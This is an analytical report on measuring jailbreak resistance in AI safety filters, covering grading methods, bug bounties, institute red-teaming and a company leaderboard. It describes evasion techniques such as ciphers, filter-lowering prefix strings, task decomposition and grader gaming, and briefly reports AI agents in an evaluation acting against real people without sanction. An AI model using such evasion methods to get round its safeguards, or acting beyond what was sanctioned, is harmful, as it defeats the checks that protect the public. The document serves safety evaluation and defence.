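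That scoring rule is strict, but it matches the harm, since an attacker needs only one leaked answer. If a model answers inappropriately 3% of the time and errors are independent, it will fail about 26% of ten-turn conversations. The same model could therefore be reported as 97% safe or 74% safe, depending on whether answers or conversations are scored. Anthropic's advice concerns the behaviour of models, but the same problem applies to a filter that scores messages one at a time.

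### Grading the answer

Every success rate depends on what the grader accepts as success. Suppose, as a harmless stand-in for weapons, that a company wants to stop its model from giving out bread recipes. A grader could ask any of five questions about an answer:

| Property | Question | Answer that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-refusal | Did the model go beyond declining? | "I can't discuss bread." |
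| Compliance | Did it attempt what the user asked? | A promise of a recipe, followed by remarks on the joy of baking |
| Relevance | Does the content match the request? | A full recipe for soup |
| Accuracy | Is it correct? | A bread recipe with the wrong oven temperature |
| Usefulness | Does it help this user beyond what she already had? | A correct recipe that is printed on every bag of flour |

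Early jailbreak studies often stopped at the first question, which makes attacks look more dangerous than they are. Two benchmarks from 2024 went further. StrongREJECT scores how specific and convincing an answer is, and HarmBench uses a trained classifier to judge whether it is harmful. But a specific, convincing answer can still be wrong, and it takes an expert to recognise an error in a weapons protocol. Usefulness also depends on the threat model, because a textbook summary might help a novice but not a chemist.

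A high refusal rate can also be misleading. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports Anthropic's point that a model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on refusals while failing people who need help. In biology and cybersecurity, the company wants models to help with legitimate requests but leave out operational details. A grader that records only "refused" or "answered" can't distinguish such a partial answer from one that includes those details. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring harmful compliance and needless refusal together.

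AI models do most of the grading because experts are slow and expensive. Business Standard reports that Anthropic found several faults in these graders, including a preference for longer answers and a tendency to overlook harmful content. A grader may mark an answer as safe because it includes a warning, even when dangerous content follows. To address these faults, Anthropic compares the grader with human experts before relying on it.

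Adaptive attacks make grading errors much worse. The attacker's search keeps whatever the grader accepts, so it can end up defeating the grader instead of the filter. If a grader wrongly accepts 1% of worthless answers, it adds about one percentage point to the success rate in a test with one attempt per task. If the attacker makes 500 attempts at each task and these errors are independent, the grader will wrongly accept at least one answer on over 99% of tasks. Nasr and colleagues found that automated graders are vulnerable in this way, and checked their successful attacks by hand.

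### The jailbreak tax

A jailbreak can get past every safeguard and still produce a poor answer, because the disguise interferes with the model's work. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss without having to grade weapons instructions. They trained or instructed models to refuse questions on mathematics or biology, used jailbreaks to get round the refusals, and compared the answers with known correct ones. The loss is:

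jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy

The second accuracy counts only the questions that the jailbroken model answered, so it separates the quality of the answers from the attack's success at getting them. In one test, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 94% of school mathematics problems. PAIR, the attack in which a language model rewrites the prompt, imposed a tax of about 91%, reducing accuracy to roughly 8%. Other attacks barely reduced accuracy, including one that fills the prompt with examples of a model complying. An attack's success at bypassing refusals had no clear relation to its tax, and the tax was no lower for larger Llama models.

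By contrast, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that jailbreaks reduced accuracy less in stronger models. They applied 28 jailbreaks, most from experienced red-teamers, to five Claude models answering multiple-choice science questions. To imitate a determined attacker, they tried ten ways of asking for each answer and kept the best result. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it could reason at length.

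Ciphers explain much of the difference. They made up 19 of the 28 jailbreaks, and a model can't answer a question it can't decode. Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't.

The two studies conflict less than their main results suggest. Nikolić and colleagues found the largest drops in performance with attacks that have a language model rewrite the prompt, which can damage the question itself. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates that leave the question intact or encode it in a recoverable form. Their strongest model, Opus 4.6, was also far more capable than any of the Llamas, but its performance could well still drop sharply if the question were rewritten.

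An average over 28 jailbreaks is a poor guide to risk in any case, because most of them no longer get past Anthropic's filters. Zhu and colleagues therefore also ran each jailbreak on 25 harmful biology prompts and recorded how often the current classifier let the exchange through. They did this for the three models that Constitutional Classifiers protect:

| Jailbreak | Exchanges the filter did not block | Accuracy lost on the science questions |
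|---|---|---|
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking | 92–100% | Under 5% |
| The next best, a prompt injection | 84% on two of the three models | 10–14% |
| Complex ciphers | 52–92% | About a third |
| Most of the others | Near 0% | Varies |

Boundary Point Jailbreaking is an automated search for a string that lowers the filter's score when placed before a request. The request stays readable, so the model can ignore the string and answer normally. Strings that lowered the score further did not make the model's answers less accurate, so this result gives defenders no reason to expect stronger evasion to produce worse answers.

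Ciphers still reduce performance, as Cunningham and colleagues' tests on Claude Opus 4 had suggested. The loss may be larger on longer tasks. In a preliminary test where the model had to act over many steps, a selection of jailbreaks reduced performance by 40% on average, even with a version of Opus 4.6 that Anthropic had never taught to refuse. The main results also come from one family of models and from harmless multiple-choice questions, which are easier than writing a working protocol. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not count on this loss of performance in a safety case unless they have measured it for the particular model, jailbreak and task. That seems right, especially since the attack with the best record of evasion was among those that reduced accuracy least.

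### What the impossibility arguments prove

If adaptive attackers keep winning, perhaps no filter can be secure. There are three theoretical arguments for this conclusion, each based on different premises.

Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a proof in 2026 in the journal *IEEE Security & Privacy*. As NIST and Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* describe it, the argument runs:

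1. The guardrails around an AI model are a finite set of rules.
2. Natural language gives an attacker unlimited ways to phrase a harmful request.
3. Kurt Gödel's theorems of 1931 show that a system built on finitely many rules has limits on what it can prove.
4. Therefore some prompt will always get the model to disregard its guardrails.

Vassilev's conclusion needs at least one more premise, that the system remains useful, because a finite rule that blocks every prompt can't be bypassed. Prompts are also not literally unlimited. Gödel's theorems concern systems with infinitely many statements, while a deployed model accepts prompts only up to a fixed length. A complete list of correct verdicts therefore exists in principle, but nobody could write it, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts of just 100 tokens. The conclusion is believable in practice, and the record of broken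 defences supports it, but the proof gives no method for finding a prompt that gets past the filter.

Glukhov and colleagues argued in 2023 that a filter can fail even if it judges every message correctly:

1. The filter judges each exchange separately.
2. Some harmful results consist of parts that are each permissible.
3. The attacker can divide the task and put the answers together.
4. Therefore the filter must either let the attacker have the whole or block permissible requests.

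An attacker can divide a harmful project into innocent questions, and a filter that examines each exchange separately may have no reason to block any of them. Similarly, no single digit of a safe's combination opens the safe. The logic is sound, so the dispute is about how often the premises hold. Dividing a weapons project this way takes knowledge of the project, which the novice in many threat models lacks, though he could perhaps ask another AI model to do it. The premise that exchanges are examined separately also fails if log analysis connects them.

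In 2025 Ball and colleagues based their argument on cryptography and on the fact that filters are usually smaller than the models they protect:

1. The filter can do less computation than the model.
2. Some puzzles hide a message until the solver has done a certain amount of computation.
3. The model will solve such a puzzle and act on the message inside.
4. Therefore a filter without enough computing power to open the puzzle can't distinguish a harmful message from a harmless one.

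The second premise is a standard but unproven cryptographic assumption. The third holds for some possible models, and the theorem is limited to those. Unlike Vassilev's argument, this one is relevant to how much work the attacker must do, because constructing the disguised prompt is easy where the premises hold.

Current systems have a milder version of the problem. Anthropic builds its second-stage classifier from Haiku 4.5, and Zhu and colleagues found ciphers that Opus 4.5 could read but Haiku 4.5 could not. However, a filter can block a message without reading it, as Anthropic's blocking of ciphers shows. A developer can also give the filter more computing power or use a probe, which the theorem doesn't cover because it applies only to filters outside the model.

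None of the three arguments tells a developer how long a particular filter will hold out against a particular attacker. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the expected cost of the first success is:

expected cost = c / q

If each attempt costs one cent, an attacker would spend about $1 to defeat a filter that lets through 1 attempt in 100, and about $100,000 to defeat one that lets through 1 in 10 million. Vassilev's proof implies that both filters can be broken, but the second would be out of reach for an attacker with $30,000. Vassilev recommends that defenders red-team constantly, make repairs after each discovery and prepare to limit the damage, until "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources".

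The $100,000 estimate assumes that the attacker guesses blindly. If he learns from each refusal and needs only a thousandth as many attempts, the cost falls to about $100. A static test can't detect that difference, so an adaptive test should report the success rate and the attempts, money and time that each success required.

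## Human red-teaming and bug bounties

A bug bounty is an offer to pay outsiders for the weaknesses they find in a product. AI developers use bounties to test filters against people who adapt their attacks. The developer picks a set of forbidden questions or tasks, gives participants access to the protected model, and pays them according to how much they get it to do. A successful attack proves that people can beat the filter. A long run of failures is harder to interpret, because it depends on who was trying, what they could earn and what counted as success.

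### How a bounty is set up

Anthropic ran its first large bounty on its classifiers for two months through HackerOne, a company that manages such programmes. According to Anthropic's 2025 paper, 800 people applied, and a Claude model graded their written answers for effort, skill and ethics. Anthropic invited 405 people, most of whom had some jailbreaking experience. Only 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the filters at least three times. Screening for ethics makes participants less likely to misuse what they learn, but it also excludes people who resemble real attackers.

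The participants had to get answers to ten questions about CBRN weapons, chosen so that the answers would not be dangerous in themselves. The choice of questions greatly affects the result. Only four reports contained a passing answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 contained one to the easiest. Anthropic therefore recommends using questions that a real attacker would need answered.

To grade the answers, Anthropic first put each question to a version of Claude without safeguards. A language model turned the main points of its answers into a checklist, and another counted how many of those points a participant's answer covered. An answer passed if:

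points covered ≥ ½ × average number covered by the unprotected model

In one published example, the checklist had 12 points and the unprotected model covered 9.2 on average, so covering five was enough to pass. This method is cheap and consistent, but it measures how closely an answer resembles another model's answer, not whether its instructions would work.

Anthropic paid up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the attack answered. It told participants how the system's filters worked together. For most of the programme, participants could submit a report, learn which answers had passed, and try once more. Real attackers don't get this help. A novice, for example, would have to follow the model's instructions to find out whether they were any good.

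Clymer and colleagues propose a time penalty for account bans, but Anthropic's estimate of the hours worked doesn't include one. The estimate therefore covers only the effort of beating the filters, and the same attack would probably take longer on a service that bans users.

Anthropic estimated those hours by dividing its logs into time slots of equal length:

hours = length of a slot × number of slots in which a participant sent a query

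The paper used the slot length that best matched the hours 69 participants reported in a survey. This gave an estimate of 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, and the headline figure of "over 3,000" comes from the lower end of that interval. If participants exaggerated their hours, the estimate is too high.

### The prototype that nobody fully defeated

Participants submitted 113 reports. None answered all ten questions, even when answers needed only half as much detail as the unprotected model gave, though nine answered more than six at that level. When Anthropic required about as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

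Anthropic traced an apparent universal jailbreak in one report to a programming error. The system was sending users up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged an answer. A test of the classifier alone would have missed this error.

Many passing answers scored higher than their usefulness justified. Participants often replaced dangerous terms with vague ones, or asked for very long answers that covered the checklist simply by being long. One answer scored 8 out of 12 on a question about a toxin without mentioning the toxin. Anthropic concluded that participants had mostly exploited the grading rather than defeated the filters.

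A later test supports this. Anthropic reran a random 10% of the participants' queries on several versions of the system. The model with no safeguards gave a passing answer to only about 16% of them, probably because participants had changed the questions so much to disguise them. Refusal training lowered that to 14%, adding the input filter lowered it to 2%, and adding both filters lowered it to 0.5%. The filters clearly stopped most of what would otherwise have worked. But participants spent some of their time gaming the checklist instead of looking for a real way through, so the number of hours overstates how thoroughly they tested the filters.

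Anthropic also used the best participant's results to estimate how much the filters would hinder a real project. Suppose a weapon requires N steps, each needing a detailed answer, and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting each answer. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the project is 0.6ᴺ, or about 0.6% for ten steps. Anthropic's version, which it calls illustrative, also allows for partial answers. Independence is doubtful, since an attacker could concentrate on the missing steps or look them up elsewhere.

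The main limitation is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have sold it. The exercise showed that a very strict filter can withstand a lot of skilled effort to break it, but left open whether a usable one could.

### The public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by its classifiers. Participants had to pass eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. In its announcement, Anthropic reported 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work.

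Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants (one a team) did in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak. It called another borderline, because the attacker had to supply parts of the last answer himself and rework the attack for some other questions. The other two used methods that did not meet the contest's definition of a universal jailbreak. Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day and later paid the four a total of $55,000.

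Whether to count one success or four depends on the purpose. A universal jailbreak is the greater danger because it is easier to reuse and share. But all four participants got detailed answers to all eight questions, which would be enough for an attacker who only wanted those answers.

These classifiers were probably less strict than the prototype, since by then Anthropic had developed a version with far fewer refusals. But the questions had also changed, anyone could take part, and an automated grader told participants immediately whether an answer had passed. Any of these differences could explain why people got through in a similar number of hours, so the different outcome does not prove that the classifiers were weaker. The demonstration also shows how much a result can depend on when a test stops. If Anthropic had planned for five days instead of seven, it would have reported that nobody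 had passed.

Anthropic points out that the demonstration helped attackers in two ways. The grader gave them faster feedback than a real attacker would get, and the company left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal operation, Anthropic could investigate users who kept triggering the filters and retrain the classifiers to fix a weakness. Both points are fair, though the second depends on noticing the attack.

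The grader also made mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and about 10% of those for one question. Anthropic found that rerunning the grader would have changed the result for 0.26% of all submissions. Anthropic regraded the two participants who had stopped one level short, so these errors probably did not change the number of winners.

### The 2026 classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues used bounties to compare four generations of classifiers. Participants again had eight CBRN questions, and an answer passed if it had half the detail of an unprotected model's. The researchers counted any attack that answered more than five questions as a "high-risk vulnerability":

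| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.89 | 1 |
| First cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 | None at full detail |
| Final system, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 | None |

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. The researchers rate it the most robust of the four because it had the fewest high-risk vulnerabilities per query. A per-query rate is appropriate because the systems received very different amounts of testing, but the final system's rate is based on only one such vulnerability. If the final system had been no better than the oldest one, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The result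 is some evidence of improvement over the oldest system, but it can't show that the final system is more robust than the exchange classifier or the first cascade.

The time needed to find an attack is even harder to compare. The final system's only high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and Cunningham and colleagues note that the quickest such discovery on every other system took less time. But the 30-hour figure comes from a single discovery, and a list of 13 vulnerabilities is likely to include one that was found quickly. On the older systems, the four attacks that got answers to all eight questions despite separate filters took an average of 27 hours to find, and the only one that did so against the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

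Anthropic also changed the bounty for the last two systems. It raised the top reward to $35,000, paid more for universal attacks and less for narrower ones, and added a 5% bonus for each answer with at least three-quarters of the detail in the unprotected model's answer. It replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones, with their checklists, for practice. The practice material should have helped people find more weaknesses, but the lower pay for narrower attacks may have led them to report fewer.

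The bounty's participants made 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak that produced answers as detailed as an unprotected model's. According to a footnote, experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the first cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A bounty can therefore miss weaknesses that more specialised attackers can find.

### The bounty before Claude Fable 5's launch

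Anthropic and Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming contests, set up a bounty on Fable 5's cyber filters. Participants had to make the model carry out offensive tasks, such as exploiting a flaw or writing ransomware, rather than answer questions. Anthropic chose tasks that its earlier models could usually complete, so that a failure would reflect the safeguards and not a lack of ability. Participants could write the system prompt and use other AI models, as long as the tested model did the essential reasoning.

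The bounty had two parts, according to Anthropic's system card. In the public part, participants attacked Claude Opus 4.8 behind very similar filters. By 5 June 2026 they had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates took on the order of 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak, but succeeded on two of the simpler tasks with methods specific to each. In the private part, participants attacked Fable 5 itself. None of their 2,000 submissions succeeded, and Anthropic later began paying them by the hour to keep them interested.

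Anthropic wrote in its launch post that the bounty had "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing". That sentence omits that the testers were attacking Opus 4.8, not Fable 5. The two systems shared a classifier, but each had its own probe, trained on its own model's activations, so the result is relevant to Fable 5 but is not a direct test of it.

The system card lists other limits. Participants had no programmatic access to the model, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks, and they couldn't rewind a conversation after a block. Identity checks and the short schedule also limited the number of attempts on Fable 5. Anthropic partly made up for these limits with an automated attacker, which could take up to 400 turns and rewind whenever the filters stopped it. It completed 5% of a set of short tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7 with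 their normal safeguards. That is a large improvement, though Anthropic built both the attacker and the defence.

### What hours without success can show

In 1,736 hours, nobody found an attack that got the 2026 system to answer all eight questions. If each hour is treated as an independent trial, the rule of three implies that the true rate could still be as high as roughly one such attack every 580 hours. That is about 14 weeks of full-time work for one person, or three weeks for a team of five.

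Even this estimate assumes that every hour is equally productive. In the first exercise, 183 people worked for an average of about 26 hours each, and many probably began with the same well-known tricks. An attack that takes one specialist 100 hours to develop may never appear in such a test, even if participants work thousands of hours in total. A more useful report would include the hours worked by the most skilled participants and the longest time anyone spent on one line of attack.

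A strict definition of success can also hide a partial failure. The high-risk vulnerability in Cunningham and colleagues' final system elicited answers to at least six of eight questions, so it arguably meets their definition of a universal jailbreak, which requires only a majority. They nevertheless report that nobody found a universal jailbreak, because their results count only attacks that elicit all eight answers. Similarly, nine reports on the 2025 prototype contained answers to more than six of ten questions, although gaming of the checklist makes those successes less worrying.

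After a model's release, too, people can disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model soon after launch, and that Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak. In its system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. Readers can't compare that with the earlier claim about universal jailbreaks without knowing how Anthropic defines "critical severity" and "universal".

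Red-teaming hours also count only for the version that participants attacked. Anthropic left its classifiers unchanged during the demonstration, so all the hours tested the same version. If a developer repairs a filter halfway through, the earlier hours no longer count as a test of the final version, because the repair may have created new gaps. In its 2025 paper, Anthropic reports that its improved classifiers did better than the prototype on old attacks, but warns that nobody had yet designed attacks against the improved classifiers.

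Finally, participants may not report everything they find. Someone with a good technique might save it for a better-paid contest, sell it or keep using it, because reporting it could lead the developer to fix the weakness. Participants in the first exercise also had little reason to improve an answer once it contained half the detail of the reference answer, because they had already earned the payment. A developer's results don't show how often participants hold back like this. Developers also withhold information. Anthropic has good reasons not to publish its target questions or successful prompts, but outsiders then have to trust its decision that an attack was only "borderline".

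### What a bounty pays and what an attacker might spend

Anthropic paid $95,000 in the first exercise, or about $20 per estimated hour. The demonstration's prizes came to about $15 an hour, and 335 of the 339 participants received nothing. These sums would not attract many experienced professionals who need the income, though some people take part for the challenge or the reputation.

The size of the top prize affects how long a participant will keep trying. Suppose a professional values her time at $100 an hour and thinks she has a 10% chance of winning $35,000. The attempt is worth $3,500 to her, so she should stop after 35 hours. A criminal with the same skill and odds who expects to make $1 million from an attack could justify 1,000 hours. Anthropic expects profits from cybercrime to motivate attackers. A bounty of this size is therefore weak evidence of what such a person would find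 after several months.

The comparison is more reassuring when the attacker is the novice with $30,000 in Clymer and colleagues' threat model. At $100 an hour, 580 hours of expert work would cost $58,000. The novice would also have to find a willing expert and would have no checklist for judging the answers. But he wouldn't need to hire an expert if someone had already published a working jailbreak.

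Anthropic's reply to such doubts, in its launch post for Fable 5, is that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and that it wants to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them at scale. The system card gives a more specific target for the cyber filters, which should withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts".

That is a sensible goal, and it is easier to check than a claim of perfect security. But it implies that a capable team might succeed within a week or two, at a price an organised criminal group could easily afford. The product's safety then depends on whether Anthropic notices the attack and repairs the filter in time. Bounties mostly don't test this, because participants have permission to attack and Anthropic has no reason to stop them.

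## Independent testing by public institutes and outside laboratories

In a bounty, the developer chooses the questions, sets the pass mark and decides whether an attack counts as universal. Outside testers can make those choices themselves. They still need the developer's help, because an ordinary account gives them limited insight into a system with several hidden layers.

### What an outside tester needs

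Testers first need accounts that the company won't ban, because testing a weapons filter means sending thousands of requests that look criminal. They can't use those accounts to test how well bans work, so they need to test bans separately, as in Clymer and colleagues' design.

Testers also need to know which layers exist and what each one checks. A criminal group could work this out by trial and error over several months, while a tester may have two weeks. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asks developers for regular technical discussions, details of the planned safeguards and the results of their own tests.

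AISI also wants to be able to turn safeguards on and off. Suppose a tester sends 100 attacks and none succeed. If she turns off the output filter and still none succeed, the other safeguards were enough to stop those attacks. If 60 now succeed, only the output filter was stopping them, and they would succeed if an attacker found a way past it. AISI also asks for a helpful-only version of the model to see how much help an attacker could get if every safeguard failed.

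Logs that show which layer blocked a request, and with what score, let a tester distinguish a near miss from an easy catch. But AISI also asks for guarantees that the company won't log the tests. A developer who kept the test prompts could train a filter on them, and the next test with the same prompts would then measure very little. The company can meet both requests by giving the tester the filter's scores and keeping no records itself.

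The time available determines which kind of test is possible. In 2024 AISI planned three levels of testing. The lightest was automated and took one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. The next added some manual attacks and took about as long. The most thorough used full expert red-teaming and could take several weeks, so ten days of access before a launch is too short for it. AISI has considered doing most of the work on an earlier, similar model, but acknowledges that nobody has settled how similar it must be.

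Finally, testers need to be free to publish their results, though they often agree to wait so that the company can make repairs. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, promised more information about its tests of OpenAI's safeguards only "after a responsible disclosure period". Such a delay protects the public if it has an end date, but without one the company can keep an embarrassing result private by never finishing the repair.

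These privileges create risks, because testers hold working jailbreaks and models without safeguards. AISI uses code names for companies and tests, and limits each staff member's access. Even so, AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It has since changed the security of its testing environment.

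### The British and American institutes

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023 and renamed it in February 2025. Its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The Commerce Department says CAISI's job includes facilitating "testing and collaborative research" on commercial AI systems (quoted in Hadley, 2026, *Guardrails Under Test*). Both institutes test what a model could do for an attacker. AISI also has a red team that tries to defeat a model's safeguards.

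The institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly, and later that year they tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. AISI's work with Anthropic and OpenAI is voluntary and has continued since. In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI's red team said his team had attacked OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, reported its findings and helped the companies fix the problems. In 2026 AISI added a partnership with Microsoft that covers safeguard testing, and began attacking the monitors that AI companies use on their own internal systems. The next section covers CAISI's retest of Claude Fable 5 after its release.

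Government tests of a model sometimes leave out its filters. In July 2026 the two institutes assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3's safeguards did not block exploit development or offensive cyber operations. The leading American models averaged about 76% on a test of exploit writing, and K3 scored 32%. But the institutes tested the American models with their system-level safeguards turned off, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The scores therefore compare the models' abilities, and a reader who took them as a comparison of products would greatly overestimate how much help with exploit writing the American companies offer the public.

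### From ten minutes to seven hours

AISI's best-known finding about safeguards concerns how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Davies compared two models released six months apart. His team needed about 10 minutes for the first and more than seven hours for the second, roughly 40 times as long. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) gives the same ratio, citing AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The team has still broken every model it has tried.

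The ratio probably overstates the change in one respect, because the team broke the first model with a public attack it already knew. The 10 minutes exclude the time somebody else spent inventing that attack, while the seven hours presumably include a search for a new one. The ratio may understate the change in another respect, because the attackers had six more months of practice by the time they reached the second model. Davies himself calls hours of work "a pretty rough metric". The comparison does show that an attack anyone could look up was enough to break the first model but not the second.

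Davies attributes the improvement more to deliberate investment, such as separate classifiers and extra training, than to models becoming more capable. He cites a competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan, in which more capable models resisted attacks somewhat better, but by far less than 40-fold. His other comparisons fit this explanation. On a single model, the team needed about five hours to get past the safeguards on biological requests, which the developer had concentrated on, and about 10 minutes for other harmful categories. Among the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours.

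A company can therefore truthfully report strong safeguards in biology while people outside the company post successful jailbreaks on other subjects. The times are also for a team of experienced professional attackers, not a novice.

### What stays confidential, and who chooses

AISI had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025. Until then it had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Much of what it still withholds, including working jailbreaks and detailed routes to a weapon, would help attackers. It also keeps its full test methods from developers so they can't prepare for the test.

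Withholding company names is harder to justify. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, states that every system could still be bypassed in some way and that protection varied across companies. Davies likewise described a tenfold gap between providers without naming them. Naming the weakest would help attackers choose a target, but they can find it by trying each product, which a hospital or a ministry choosing a supplier can't easily do. Confidentiality may also be necessary for access. Nothing obliges a company to cooperate before release, so one that expected a bad result to become public could decline to take part.

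AISI chooses which risks to study and concentrates on models it expects to match or exceed the best available. The developer decides whether and when to provide early access, and which safeguards the tester can switch off. In 2024 AISI judged the science "too nascent" for outside tests to give confident assurance that a system is safe, and it doesn't claim that testing under this arrangement certifies anything.

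### FAR.AI's comparison of four companies

FAR.AI, by contrast, named the companies. Its *AI Security Leaderboard*, from July 2026, compares Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. The testers attacked them through the same APIs that paying customers use. They could not switch off individual layers of defence, so the results describe each product as a whole.

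The testers began with 67 techniques, most adapted from published papers, code and online forums, and a few of their own. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, 21 add something persuasive around it, 17 change its format or encoding, and 6 ask for more after the first answer. Techniques rarely work alone. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, says in Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that attacks succeed mainly by combining them, and that many of the best resemble conning a credulous person more than hacking.

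The 67 techniques can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. FAR.AI tested 1,000 combinations chosen at random and 500 that one experienced red-teamer assembled from techniques that tend to work, without tailoring them to a particular model. Both sets covered the 23 techniques that carry the request about evenly.

FAR.AI then tested whether each combination could extract answers to harmful requests, which it calls goals. It used 360 goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical questions that didn't mention a motive, and specialists reviewed these. The other half openly stated a harmful purpose. When FAR.AI made each request ten times without a jailbreak, the models almost always refused. The main exception was Grok 4.5, which gave at least one harmful answer to 15 of the 180 technical questions.

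Testing every combination on every goal would have taken 540,000 attempts per model. FAR.AI used a funnel to discard weak combinations early, separately for each model and domain:

| Stage | Goals per domain | Needed to continue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50%, or 4 goals |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 50%, or 12 goals |
| 3 | All 72 | 75%, or 54 goals, to count as universal |

The first stage needed only 60,000 attempts per model. It discards few good attacks, because a combination that works on 75% of goals has about a 3% chance of succeeding on fewer than four out of eight.

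### What the search found

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random combinations | From 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

A combination appears in the table if it was universal in at least one domain. On Grok, 6% of random combinations succeeded, compared with 77% of the expert's. On Gemini, the figures were 2% and 46%. The expert mostly found more ways through the same weak points, since the domains where random search succeeded most often were also the ones where the expert did. Earlier models from the same companies showed a similar pattern, with no universal jailbreaks found for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 and many found for Grok 4.3.

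FAR.AI also recorded how often each company blocked the plain requests before its model had generated anything, which gives a rare outside view of where the input filters operate. Averaged over the two halves of the question set, the figures are:

| Domain | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 100% | 90% | 99% | 82% |
| Cyber | 100% | 88% | 0% | 0% |
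| Chemical | 100% | 1% | 1% | 39% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 100% | 11% | 0% | 6% |
| Explosives | 100% | 8% | 0% | 0% |

Google and SpaceXAI evidently filtered biology heavily and most other subjects little or not at all. Biology was also the only domain where random search found no universal jailbreak on either of their models, so the filters probably helped, though the companies may also have trained their models harder on biology. Gleave attributes the focus on biology to the fact that all developers started there, and the line between acceptable and dangerous questions is also relatively clear in that field.

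GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks in chemistry and explosives even though OpenAI rarely blocked the plain requests before generation, so refusal training or checks on the answer must have provided most of the protection there. SpaceXAI blocked 39% of plain chemical requests to Grok, but the attacks still succeeded in chemistry and other domains.

Fable 5 got its perfect score when FAR.AI tested it in the week of 13 July, before Anthropic narrowed the model's broad biology filter, so the score can't show how well the narrower filter resists attacks. The leaderboard also doesn't measure false alarms, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score.

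### Where $58 and $14,000 come from

FAR.AI's headline costs are simple averages:

average cost = money spent on the search / number of universal jailbreaks found

For Grok 4.5 the average was $58, which implies that random search cost about $3,700 for its 63 jailbreaks. For Gemini 3.1 Pro it was $278, or about $5,000 for 18. For the other two models the formula would divide by zero, so FAR.AI used the rule of three, by which an empty search is still compatible with an average of up to three jailbreaks per search. The lowest plausible cost is therefore:

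minimum average cost = cost of the search / 3

FAR.AI puts this at about $14,200. It is a lower bound because the true rate of universal jailbreaks could be anywhere from three per 1,000 combinations down to zero, and the cost rises without limit as the rate falls. The bound offers limited reassurance, since three per 1,000 would still mean about 300,000 universal jailbreaks among 100 million combinations. It also applies to the average attacker who searches at random, and a lucky one could pay much less. If three in 1,000 combinations worked, an attacker would have a 26% chance of finding one within the first 100 tried.

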